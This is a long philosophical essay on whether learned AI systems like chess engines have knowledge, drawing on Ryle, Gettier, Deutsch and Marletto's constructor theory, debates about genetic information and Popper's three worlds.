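# Whether learned AI systems can be said to have knowledge

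## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who can have it and how they get it. Its standard examples of knowers are people, with animals as an occasional hard case. Computer programs that learn from data are a newer hard case. People who work with these programs often say that one of them "knows" something. Whether that is literally true depends on what knowledge is, and philosophers disagree about that.

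Chess is a convenient place to start because nobody disputes how well the programs play. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a special-purpose machine with 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. Stockfish is a free program that its developers describe as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) adapted Stockfish to run on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a desktop processor from 1995. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 90 per cent. With ten seconds a move on that machine, the adapted Stockfish plays at about 3110 Elo, while Crafty, a competitive program from 1996, plays at about 2380. Kasparov's rating was just under 2800.

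The processor is the same in both cases, but the information in the machine's memory differs, and that difference is worth more than 700 points. This is the best reason for saying that Stockfish knows something about chess that Crafty does not, because "knows" refers to whatever explains the gap. The word calls for caution because it also raises expectations. A person who played that well could explain why a move is good and would hardly be baffled by a position that a beginner understands, but a program's results alone guarantee neither. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, reports critics who call it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit AI systems with even a subset of human-like knowledge, because doing so misleads people about the technology's limits.

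### Knowing that and knowing how

Some of the disagreement arises because "know" has two uses. One can know that Turin is in Italy, which is a fact, or know how to swim, which looks more like an ability. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position. A further maxim about when to apply the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how is shown in performance and does not reduce to knowing facts.

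Unlike this bad player, Stockfish recites nothing and plays superbly. On Ryle's account, there is a decent case that it knows how to play chess, whether or not it knows any facts.

Ryle's opponents, whom he called intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, roughly the fact that such-and-such is a way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a counterexample. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows the fact but still can't swim. Intellectualists usually reply that the beginner must grasp the fact in a practical way. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, has modelled this practical grasp on a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already carry out. A chess program might have this kind of grasp, but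 intellectualists still take know-how to be knowledge of a fact, so the program would also need to meet the other requirements for knowing a fact.

Deciding whether learned AI systems have know-how would not settle whether they also know facts, which is what we claim when we say that a network knows its queen is under attack or that a language model knows the capital of France.

### The traditional definition

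For knowledge of facts, philosophers usually start from the traditional definition, which says that a person S knows a proposition p if and only if:

- p is true;
- S believes p;
- S is justified in believing p.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), twentieth-century critics of this "traditional" definition were the first to spell it out, and few epistemologists now think that its three conditions are enough. The main reason is Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), which describes two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten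 coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

Philosophers have tried to repair the definition by adding a fourth condition that rules out this kind of luck. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that no condition independent of truth can do this, because one can always take a justified false belief that meets the new condition and change the story so that the belief is true by accident.

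A chess program seems to run into trouble sooner, at the second condition. Belief here means full belief, something like being sure that p or being committed to it. A chess network outputs numbers, perhaps 0.6 for one move and 0.2 for another, and it is hard to find in them a commitment to anything being true. Some writers on language models take the same view. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that these models have beliefs or intentional states (mental states that are about something) and grants them only "knowledge-like functional states". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a proposal by Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who speak of "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a human's grounded, conceptual understanding.

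The strength of the objection depends on what belief is. Epistemologists discuss a man called Walter, who comes home to find that his house has burned down and exclaims, "I don't believe it." The standard response is that he does believe it, because otherwise we couldn't explain why he phones his insurance company. This response infers belief from behaviour. By the same test, there is some case for saying that a chess program believes its queen is in danger if it moves the queen away when something attacks it and leaves it in place when nothing does. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what Walter has that the program lacks, which might be consciousness or the ability to give reasons.

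Colin Radford argued against the belief condition in 1966. In his example, Albert takes a history quiz and is convinced that he is guessing, but he gives the right year for the death of Queen Elizabeth (1603) and answers most of the other questions correctly. Radford concludes that Albert knows the answer without believing it, because he once learned the dates and never forgot them. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he doesn't know the date after all. Only the last of these views counts against saying that a learned AI system has knowledge.

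### Information that has effects

Knowledge can also be defined without mentioning a believer. On the causal-influence definition, knowledge is information that affects what happens, in the sense that what happens would have been different if the information had been different. On the persistence definition, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, knowledge is information that, once physically present in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain so. Molnar (2021), in *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, defends Deutsch's view and sees it as a merit that the definition mentions neither justification nor any mental state, so Gettier's cases do not apply to it.

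The persistence definition is the stricter of the two. Keeping itself in existence is an effect, so any information that satisfies the persistence definition also satisfies the causal-influence definition. A shopping list satisfies only the causal-influence definition. If it had listed rice instead of pasta, the shopper would have bought rice, but nothing written on it tends to stop the shopper from throwing it away afterwards. A recipe so good that cooks keep copying it out for their friends satisfies both definitions.

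Both definitions are about what information does. Other accounts of knowledge are about where a state comes from, and a thermostat shows the difference. In an old mechanical thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, and at a set temperature it breaks an electrical contact and the boiler stops. The strip tracks the temperature, because its shape depends on the temperature and would differ if the temperature differed. The thermostat uses the strip's shape, because the boiler's behaviour depends on it, and pushing the strip with a finger turns the boiler off. Tracking and use can each exist without the other. If someone cuts the wire, the strip goes on tracking the temperature to no effect. A strip locked in one position by rust still controls the boiler but no longer tracks anything.

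The causal-influence definition requires use, whereas tracking is closer to Robert Nozick's 1981 proposal that a person knows something only if he would not have believed it had it been false. Tracking is also close to Alvin Goldman's 1967 causal theory, which in its simplest form says that the fact must cause the belief. Goldman's theory concerns the causes of a state, while the causal-influence definition concerns its effects. Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's condition because it implies, for example, that George knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This is a serious objection to requiring tracking for all knowledge, but a weak one to testing whether a network's internal state varies with the safety of its queen.

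A definition may also require both tracking and use. Fred Dretske, who wanted an account on which a frog or his dog could know things, came close to this. He asked what an animal would gain from justification if it had already inherited a reliable mechanism for forming beliefs and a disposition to act on them. Dretske still spoke of beliefs, and there is a reason to require something like them. A working thermostat has both tracking and use, so a definition that requires nothing more implies that the thermostat knows, in some thin sense, how warm the room is. Measuring correlation does not help to separate systems that know from those that do not, either. Mutual information, for example, measures in bits how much knowing one thing's state reduces uncertainty about another's, but it does not show whether one causes the other.

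### What is inside a chess program

A thermostat has one internal state that matters, and a modern chess program has a great many. Most of them belong to a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers. The position goes in as a list of numbers, for instance a 1 if there is a white knight on f3 and a 0 if there isn't. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

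$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ji}$ are the unit's weights, $b_j$ is a constant that training also sets, and $f$ might only turn negative sums into zero. The result $a_j$ is the unit's activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same while the activations change with every position. So any lasting knowledge of chess the network has is in the weights. Anything like noticing that a queen is under attack in the current position would have to be in the activations.

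The weights start out random, and training changes them. In self-play, the program plays against itself, and after each batch of games a training procedure compares the network's outputs with what happened. For every weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the outputs closer to what happened, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After very many such steps, the network's outputs are good enough to win games. The programmers supply the rules of chess, the layout of the network and the training procedure, but they don't need to supply any human games.

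Such a program proposes moves with a policy network, which maps a position to a probability for each legal move. A second output usually estimates who is winning. A program could play the move with the highest probability, but strong programs first run a tree search, which examines possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. Suppose the policy network gives a probability of 70 per cent to capturing a pawn with the queen, but the search finds that the queen would be trapped three moves later. The program then plays something else. Self-play training of this type uses the search result as the policy network's target, so the next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the capture a lower probability before any search begins.

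Carlini lists three ways to get stronger at chess: analyse more moves, analyse better moves, or analyse moves better. Search does the first, and on the fastest hardware Stockfish analyses more than 500 million positions a second. A policy network helps with the second, and a network that evaluates positions helps with the third. This division matters for the question of knowledge. A good move is evidence about the whole program, but it may be weak evidence about the network because the search may have corrected a poor suggestion.

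### Probes and interventions

Researchers often use a probe to find out what information a network's activations contain. To test for threats to the queen, they run the network on thousands of chess positions, record its activations, label each position according to whether the queen is under attack, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe predicts correctly on new positions, the activations contain the information. In a loose sense, the raw position contains it too, because the board determines whether the queen is under attack, and a big enough classifier could work that out without the network. Probes therefore have to be small, so that success means the network has already done most of the computation.

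Even so, researchers add the probe themselves, and the rest of the network may never use the pattern it reads, just as a thermostat's strip keeps bending after someone cuts the wire. A probe is therefore evidence of tracking, but not of use. Evidence of use requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the network's activity and observe the output. They can remove a component or set it to zero (ablation), or replace its activations with others, such as those recorded on a different position (patching). If they alter the activations so that the probe indicates a threat where there is none, and the network now moves its queen, then the move depended on that state.

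Interventions can mislead too. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a language model to play chess with "latent thoughts", lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself in place of written reasoning. It was a very weak player: after the last stage of training, only 61 per cent of its moves were legal. Replacing the thoughts with one fixed list for every board, or adding random noise to them, made no detectable difference to its play. Removing them altogether made its play slightly worse, and replacing them with exact zeros cut the share of legal moves to 9 per cent. The zeros probably broke the calculation because they were so unlike any input in training, but a researcher who had tried only the zeros might well have concluded that the model was relying on information about the board in its latent thoughts. A researcher can also wrongly conclude that a network does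 not use some information, because the network may hold it in two places, and changing one of them will then show no effect.

### Having knowledge and creating it

Even if the probes and interventions give positive results, and some definition allows that Stockfish knows a good deal about chess, it doesn't follow that Stockfish discovered any of it. The Stockfish team trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from another program, Leela Chess Zero, which learned by self-play. Crafty, in 1996, judged positions by rules that its programmer had written. If someone copies Stockfish onto a second computer, the copy's moves depend on its weights exactly as the original's do, so the copy has whatever knowledge the original has without having created any of it.

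People can also have knowledge they did not create, as a schoolchild can know Pythagoras's theorem without having discovered it. Whether a system has knowledge is a question about its present state, and probes, interventions and the quality of its play are all evidence about that. To decide whether it created the knowledge, we need to look at the history: what the programmers wrote in, what the training data already contained, and whether anyone or anything had the knowledge before.

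## Genes: information that keeps itself in existence

Deutsch's main example of knowledge without a believer is the information in DNA. Under the persistence definition in *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch 2012), knowledge is information that tends to keep itself in existence. The paper adds that knowledge survives criticism, testing, random noise and error-correction. Following Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that knowledge can exist without anyone knowing it. Genes fit the definition because they cause their environment to turn raw materials into another organism of the same kind, which carries the same genes. Mutation keeps producing rival versions of genes, and living things today carry the versions that persisted.

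A shorter definition, "information with causal power", is also attributed to Deutsch. The evidence is second-hand, from a Philosophy Forum poster named Hrvoje, who attributes the phrase to a tweet and a TED interview and lists Deutsch's earlier wordings, including "useful information". Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) puts the phrase in quotation marks and cites *The Algorithmic Origin of Life* (2013) by Sara Walker and Paul Davies, who argued that life began when information gained control over the matter that carries it. So the idea, and perhaps the wording, has a source outside Deutsch's work.

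The short form is looser than the long one because it amounts to the causal-influence definition, which even a shopping list satisfies. The difference matters for genes because a damaged gene can have enormous effects and still fail to keep itself in existence.

### Tasks and constructors

Chiara Marletto, a physicist at Oxford, developed constructor theory with Deutsch. Physicists usually predict what will happen from an initial state and laws of motion. Constructor theory is instead an attempt to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why.

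The basic concept is a task, a list of inputs each paired with the output it should become. Turning a coin over, for example, is a task with two pairs: heads becomes tails, and tails becomes heads.

A constructor for a task is anything that turns the inputs into the right outputs and keeps its ability to do it again. Iron is one when it catalyses the reaction of nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia, since the iron is still there afterwards. The second condition is strict. Deutsch imagines a machine that stops working after a certain number of runs because its battery is flat. The last run leaves behind something that can't perform the task, so the machine was not a constructor before that run. By the same reasoning it was not one before the run before that either, and so it never was. (The machine without its battery may still be a constructor for a different task, one whose inputs include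 a charged battery.)

All real machines make mistakes and wear out, so they only approximate constructors. A task counts as possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how closely a machine can approximate a constructor for it.

A constructor does not have to be a physical object. Deutsch's example is the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved as a monument by replacing each plank as it rotted. Over the centuries the planks change, the Athenians die, and someone has to recopy the scroll with the ship's plans. Only the information in the plans, and in the ideas that lead new Athenians to maintain the ship, both causes the repairs and survives unchanged. Deutsch calls this information an abstract constructor, and he considers knowledge the most important kind.

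### Why accurate construction needs a recipe

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that under quantum mechanics, anything as specialised as an organism is infinitely unlikely to reproduce itself accurately unless the laws of motion happen to suit it. If he were right, evolution would not fully explain why living things look designed, because the laws would contain some of the design. To answer him, Marletto asks what accurate construction requires if the laws contain no biological designs.

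She calls these "no-design laws" and gives them two conditions. The first is that generic resources can perform only a few simple tasks, and only to limited accuracy. Generic resources are things in effectively unlimited supply, such as water, light, simple catalysts and small organic molecules. The second condition is that generic resources acting on one another never produce a good constructor for anything more complicated. Laws under which bacteria assembled themselves out of a warm pond would break this second condition.

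A car factory, F, turns raw materials into cars with high accuracy. F doesn't occur in nature, and iron ore doesn't become a car by itself, so F has to break the job into smaller jobs. Any of those that are still complicated must be broken down again, until every step is one that happens without any design, such as an aluminium coating oxidising in the open air. Such steps are not specific to cars and could also be used to make saucepans. The choice of steps, their order and what they act on are specific to cars. Marletto concludes that F has two parts, V, which carries out the steps and is not specific to cars, and P, the recipe, which is a sequence of instructions $(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N)$ that determines what V does next.

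Many machines have no separate recipe. In a mechanical clock, for example, the shapes of the gears determine the order of operations. This is consistent with the argument so far, because P is whatever in F is specific to the task. The recipe has to take a separate form only because machines wear out.

Every constructor under no-design laws wears out, so F stays accurate only if something replaces both V and P before they fail. Replacing V is relatively easy, because robots can build robots if they have a recipe. To replace P, Marletto says, something copies the old P one small unit at a time, by a process that works the same way whatever the units encode. The laws of physics can't supply a new P, because they contain no designs. If building P took a recipe, that second recipe would wear out too and need a third, and so on.

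Most objects can't be copied with arbitrarily high accuracy. Marletto considers a three-dimensional scanner used to build a copy of a bacterium from simple raw materials. The scanner can't distinguish a feature of the bacterium from a defect or a scanning error, which limits how accurate the copy can be. A sequence of simple, interchangeable units doesn't have this problem.

The units must also be digital. Suppose that each act of copying adds a small random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a unit can take any value between 0 and 1, nothing marks 0.97 as a damaged 1, and errors pile up. After $n$ copies the typical error is

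$$\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

so with an error of 0.01 per copy, the original value is lost after about 10,000 copies. If the only permitted values are 0 and 1, the copier can restore 0.97 to 1 every time. A unit then goes wrong only when a single copy adds an error of more than 0.5, which is fifty standard deviations. DNA has four permitted letters and nothing in between. The enzyme that copies it puts in a wrong letter roughly once in a hundred thousand, and proofreading and repair bring that down to about one in a billion.

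So an accurate constructor must contain a digital recipe that is copied. Marletto calls the information in the recipe knowledge, because it acts as a constructor and causes itself to remain in physical form. This is the persistence definition again, with the added argument that anything capable of accurate, complicated construction must contain knowledge.

Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief can accept all of the physics and still not call the recipe knowledge, because the derivation doesn't show that it deserves the same word as what a historian knows about the Tudors. The argument for using the same word is that human ideas and genes share a property that hardly any other information has. In a passage that Eliason quotes from *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes brains and DNA as general-purpose stores that evolved to hold two kinds of information, and observes that both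 kinds tend to keep themselves in existence. He thinks such information is very unlikely to arise except through evolution or thought. That is a reason to use one word, perhaps a good one, but it depends on a judgement about which similarities matter.

The derivation also applies only to accurate constructors. Crystals and short strands of RNA copy themselves inaccurately, and they don't need a recipe to do so. Marletto relies on this exception, because otherwise evolution would need knowledge before it could produce any.

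### A gene and a ribosome

In a living cell, the recipe is DNA and the rest of the cell is the machinery, or "vehicle". John von Neumann worked out the logic in the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The cell uses its recipe R twice. One part of the vehicle, B, follows the recipe to build a new vehicle V, and another part, C, copies the recipe without following it. With N for raw materials and W for waste:

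$$N \xrightarrow{\;B[R]\;} (V, W) \qquad\qquad N \xrightarrow{\;C[R]\;} (R, W)$$

If B makes a mistake, the new cell has a faulty part. The division prevents its descendants from inheriting the fault, because they build their own parts from the recipe.

Ribosomes are a large part of B. A ribosome is a cluster of large molecules that reads an RNA copy of a gene three letters at a time and makes a protein by joining amino acids into a chain. The human gene for beta-globin, a component of haemoglobin, has the sequence CCT GAG GAG AAG near its start. The RNA copy has U wherever the DNA has T. The ribosome adds, in turn, proline for CCU, glutamate for each GAG and lysine for AAG. If the first GAG in the gene is GTG instead, the ribosome adds valine in that place, and the person has the sickle-cell form of haemoglobin.

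The ribosome comes through this unchanged and can start again, so it is a constructor, or close to one. The RNA also comes through unchanged, but Deutsch points out that it plays a different role from the other catalysts because it determines which protein they make. He and Marletto call the ribosome a programmable constructor, and the sequence is its program. In Marletto's notation, V[P] is the ribosome with a particular sequence in it, and it performs the task of turning loose amino acids into one particular chain. With another sequence, the same ribosome performs a different task. Drug companies rely on this when they insert the human insulin gene into bacteria, whose ribosomes then make insulin even though bacteria don't normally produce it.

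The gene's letters satisfy the causal-influence definition within minutes, because different letters would have produced a different chain. They satisfy the persistence definition only through a much longer loop. The chain folds and joins others to make haemoglobin, haemoglobin carries oxygen, the person lives long enough to have children, and the children's cells contain the sequence. Most of that loop happens outside the DNA and depends on lungs, food and other people, which is why Deutsch's definition includes the words "suitable environment".

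### Useful, broken and selfish

The working beta-globin gene is the easy case. Molnar's version of Deutsch's theory also requires that most variants of the information would not get themselves copied, and the gene meets this condition. Some changes to it leave the protein unchanged, since GAG and GAA both code for glutamate. Most changes that do have an effect make the gene work less well, which Deutsch regards as a mark of both good adaptations and good explanations.

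Queen Victoria carried a copy of the gene for a blood-clotting protein, factor IX, with one wrong letter. Her great-grandson Alexei, heir to the Russian throne, inherited it, and Alexei's bleeding gave Rasputin a place at court. Without the mutation, a fair amount of Russian history might have been different, so the mutation is knowledge by the causal-influence definition. That seems wrong. The persistence definition excludes the mutation because, before modern treatment, boys who inherited it often died young and childless, so the sequence tended to remove itself.

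Except for that letter, Alexei's copy was a working gene, and one correction would have restored it. The definition classifies information as knowledge or not, and gives no way to measure how much knowledge a damaged sequence retains. It therefore can't support the claim that Alexei's copy still contained nearly all of the knowledge.

A gene can also break without harm. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans can't, because a gene for one of the enzymes broke in an ancestor some 60 million years ago. Our cells still copy the remains of that gene every time they divide, and they would copy a changed letter just as accurately. The remains don't meet the definition, because the sequence persists without causing its own persistence.

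The usual explanation for the loss is that those ancestors ate plenty of fruit. If so, the gene stopped counting as knowledge before it broke. It still made vitamin C, but that did nothing to preserve the gene in animals that already had enough. The same sequence can therefore be knowledge in one environment and not in another. The best-known example is the sickle-cell variant. Two copies cause a serious disease, but one copy protects against severe malaria, and in parts of Africa where malaria is common, more than one person in ten carries it. Where there is no malaria, natural selection tends to remove it.

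"Selfish" DNA is a harder test. In 1980 two pairs of biologists, Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, and Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, argued that some DNA spreads through genomes because it is good at getting copied, even though it does nothing for the organism. One human example is a sequence called LINE-1. It codes for proteins that cut the cell's DNA, make a DNA version of LINE-1's own RNA and insert it at the cut. The human genome contains about half a million copies, of which around a hundred still work. The others are too incomplete or damaged to copy themselves, so they persist in the same passive way as the vitamin C gene.

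The persistence definition implies that the working copies are knowledge. Their sequence causes more of the same sequence to exist, and most changes to it would stop that. The definition doesn't require them to benefit the organism. *The Evolution of Culture* (Taking Children Seriously, 2023) gives Richard Dawkins's general explanation: the variant of a gene that succeeds is the one that changes its holder's behaviour in a way that makes it more likely to be transmitted than its rivals. A variant can do that by helping its holder, but it doesn't have to.

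Deutsch's remarks about useful genes suggest what LINE-1 would be knowledge of. In an interview with Carroll, *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, he discusses Dawkins's idea that a genome contains a blueprint of the environment that shaped it. Someone who had never heard of the Earth's atmosphere might be able to infer it from the genome of a bat. The environment that shaped LINE-1 is the inside of a cell, and a biologist with only its sequence could infer, for instance, that the cell has ribosomes and DNA that can be cut and added to. So LINE-1 is knowledge of how to get copied in cells like ours. This knowledge doesn't have to benefit the organism, just as a burglar's knowledge of locks doesn't have to benefit the householder. It is much closer to Ryle's knowing how than to knowing that something is the case.

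### Do genes carry information at all?

All of this assumes that genes contain information in some interesting sense, which philosophers of biology have debated for decades. Nobody disputes the statistical sense, in which two things carry information about each other if they vary together, as smoke and fire do. Genes vary with traits, so they carry information about traits.

But other causes of development also carry information in this statistical sense. In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. If the genes are held fixed and the temperature varies, the temperature carries all the information about sex. Susan Oyama, and later Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, generalised this into the parity argument. If genes carry information only in the statistical sense, then temperature, nutrition and the contents of the egg carry it just as well,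 and there is no good reason to say that the genes contain the program and everything else merely helps to run it.

John Maynard Smith replied in *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000) that genes carry information in a richer sense, closer to the way a sentence does. Natural selection shaped a gene's sequence because of what the sequence brings about, and no comparable process shaped the weather. On this view a gene, like a sentence but unlike smoke, can also be in error. Victoria's clotting gene would contain a mistake because it didn't do what selection shaped such genes to do.

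Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that being selected for an effect is not enough to make something carry a message about that effect. Legs evolved for walking, but they carry no message about walking. He accepts that genes code for the order of amino acids in a protein, because the cell reads them three letters at a time by a fairly arbitrary scheme. But in his view they code for nothing beyond that, even though a gene may also affect traits such as height or temperament.

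Griffiths argued in *Genetic Information: A Metaphor in Search of a Theory* (2001) that even if selection does confer meaning, genes are not the only inherited things that have it. Organisms also inherit chemical marks on their DNA, substances that the mother puts into the egg and, in some species, nests and burrows. Selection has shaped some of these for their effects on offspring, so they would also carry information in Maynard Smith's sense. Kim Sterelny and others were happy to accept that. Full parity still fails, because gravity and the weather don't carry information in this sense.

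More recent work has tried to measure the difference. C. Kenneth Waters argued that a cell needs many things to make RNA, but that in bacteria DNA accounts for the actual differences between one RNA molecule and another. In 2015 Griffiths and several co-authors proposed measuring this kind of specificity by the mutual information between a cause $C$ and an effect $E$ when an experimenter sets the value of $C$, written $\hat{C}$.

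$$I(\hat{C};E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

Here $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the effect in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty left once the experimenter has set the cause. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this version separates causes from correlates. DNA scores high on it, but other molecules can also score high. In animals and plants, some of these molecules cut up the RNA copy of a gene and join selected pieces before a ribosome reads it. As a result, the RNA from one fruit-fly gene, *Dscam*, has 38,016 possible versions. If all were equally likely, specifying one would take about 15 bits, and the gene's sequence alone doesn't determine which one is made.

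Marletto cites Maynard Smith's paper without entering the dispute, but her derivation gives the defenders of genes a new argument. She agrees that the recipe is incomplete, because it leaves out every step that happens by itself. She quotes the biologist George C. Williams, who compared organisms to a builder letting gravity hold things in place for a while. The recipe is still special because the cell copies it but rebuilds the rest from scratch. The temperature of a turtle's nest affects the turtle but doesn't make the next nest equally warm.

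The line between copying and rebuilding is not perfectly sharp. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn described single-celled *Paramecium* in which some rows of tiny surface hairs were reversed. The cells' descendants inherited the reversed rows for hundreds of generations without any change in their genes, because existing rows guide the placement of new ones. By the persistence definition, the arrangement of the rows may well count as a little knowledge outside the DNA. Deutsch and Marletto can accept this, since they define knowledge without mentioning genes, and Marletto argues only that this sort of copying cannot reproduce something complicated to high accuracy.

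Godfrey-Smith's objection is stronger against claims about what a gene is knowledge of than against the claim that it is knowledge. Deutsch's persistence definition requires a sequence to have effects and to last, but not to mean anything. If genes code only for chains of amino acids, then nothing in a bat's DNA is about air, though a clever biologist could infer from it that air exists, much as a geologist infers from a pebble that there was once a river. Deutsch's remarks about blueprints go beyond his definition and need a separate defence.

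### The 2026 proposal for a test

A physical definition of knowledge should have observable consequences. In *Tests of constructor theory* (June 2026), Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral suggest looking for a relationship between how much knowledge a system contains, how noisy its environment is and how fast it deteriorates. They conjecture that systems that deteriorate less in noisy or fluctuating conditions must contain more knowledge.

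Marletto and colleagues base their measure of deterioration on a quantity called relative deterioration, which combines how inaccurately a machine performs its task with how much of its ability it loses through repetition. Marletto and others introduced it for a model made of interacting qubits, and a team led by Marco Genovese has studied it experimentally with single photons. For organisms, or for artificial systems that maintain themselves, Marletto and colleagues suggest applying heat, radiation, chemical instability or noise in the signals between parts. Experimenters would then measure how faithfully the system replicates, how stable its structure is, how efficient its metabolism remains or how long it lasts. If the conjecture is right, organisms with elaborate repair mechanisms should last longer, and those with little knowledge should decline quickly once the noise passes some threshold.

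The difficulty is measuring the knowledge. There is no agreed measure, and the authors describe the theory of knowledge within constructor theory as still under development. They suggest four possible stand-ins:

- algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce a given sequence;
- capacity for error correction;
- adaptive flexibility;
- the amount of information it would take to reproduce the system's maintenance processes.

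Algorithmic complexity is the most precise of these and probably the worst. A random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so it scores higher than any gene of the same length. Quantity of DNA is no better. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives roughly a thousand times the dose of radiation that would kill a person, yet its genome is smaller than that of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

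Error-correction capacity, by contrast, is so close to resistance to deterioration that a correlation between the two would be unsurprising. Adaptive flexibility is vague until someone specifies which changes an organism has to adapt to, and it will differ between heat and radiation. The fourth stand-in is the closest to what Marletto means by a recipe. But calculating it requires deciding which parts of the maintenance are due to the organism's own information and which are due to the environment, which is the question the parity argument raised.

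A more controlled experiment would compare strains of one organism. Biologists already know that disabling *recA*, a DNA-repair gene, makes *Deinococcus* far more sensitive to radiation. This fits the conjecture, but any account in which the gene helps repair DNA would also explain it. To support constructor theory in particular, Marletto and her co-authors would need a measure of knowledge that can be calculated before the irradiation and that predicts how well each strain will do.

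## Ideas and books: must knowledge be true, believed or read?

It is easy to leave the believer out of a definition of knowledge when discussing genes, because nobody supposes that DNA believes anything. It is harder when discussing ideas, because people believe or disbelieve them, and because an idea can be plainly false. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1968) made the best-known argument for leaving the believer out here too.

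### Popper's three worlds

Popper distinguishes three "worlds", though he adds that one could count them differently. The first contains physical objects, and the second contains states of mind, including dispositions to act. The third contains what people think, rather than the act of thinking it, and includes theories, problems, arguments and the contents of books. Popper's later lecture *Three Worlds* (1978) uses the Bible as an example. Two editions may look very different as physical objects, but if they contain the same sentences in the same order, they are copies of one third-world object.

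In Popper's view, people made the third world but don't control it. They invented the sequence of whole numbers, for instance, but nobody decided which ones would be prime.

Popper's opponents agree that theories and books exist, but say that a book merely expresses its author's state of mind and produces similar states in its readers, so two worlds are enough. Popper answers with two thought experiments in which a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everything people have learned, including how to use the tools. In the first, libraries and people's capacity to learn from them survive, and Popper thinks civilisation might recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and he expects no recovery for many millennia.

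People's minds are in the same state on the morning after the catastrophe in both experiments, so the difference in what follows must come from the libraries. This is a good argument against locating all knowledge in minds, but a weaker one for a third world, because libraries are physical objects and a sceptic can say that the marks on their pages later cause changes in people's heads. The sceptic still has to admit that the order of the marks matters. If the catastrophe had left all the paper and ink in place but shuffled the letters, people would be no better off than in the second experiment. The causal-influence definition requires the order of the marks to matter, and one can accept that without deciding whether Popper's third world exists.

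The first experiment also assumes that books are enough. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None of them managed it from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had argued that science depends on skills that scientists can't fully put into words. Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, uses Polanyi's ideas to correct distortions that she thinks Popper introduced by leaving the knowing subject out of epistemology. Popper's survivors would have the books but not these skills, so they might be stuck for longer than he expected.

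### The book that nobody reads

Unlike the first experiment, in which somebody eventually reads the books, Popper's next example has no reader and no author in the usual sense. A computer calculates and prints a series of books of logarithms, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive them but find them too cumbersome to use, and nobody will ever look at many of the figures. Popper maintains that each figure still contains objective knowledge.

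Popper argues against the feeling that a book is only paper with black spots until someone understands it. He points out that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left. He also describes a nesting box in his garden that birds seemed not to notice for some years, until some blue tits inspected it, started to build and soon gave up. Whether the box suited them was an objective question all along. In the same way, Popper says, a book only needs to be something that somebody could understand, even if that is a visitor from space after the human race has died out.

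This condition is easy to meet. A file containing the weights of a chess network may well meet it, provided that someone could in principle work out what the weights contain. False books meet it as easily as true ones, and Popper accepts this. He says that Plato's realm of ideas was unchanging and true, while his own third world is man-made and includes false theories.

Deutsch says he is adopting Popper's conception, but the logarithms show that he adopts only part of it. Suppose a printer fault puts a 6 in place of a 5 in the fortieth decimal place of one logarithm, and nobody ever looks at it. The error changes nothing else that happens, so the figure is not knowledge by the causal-influence definition. It isn't knowledge by the persistence definition either, because it does nothing to keep itself in print. Popper's condition concerns what someone could understand, whereas the other two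 definitions concern effects.

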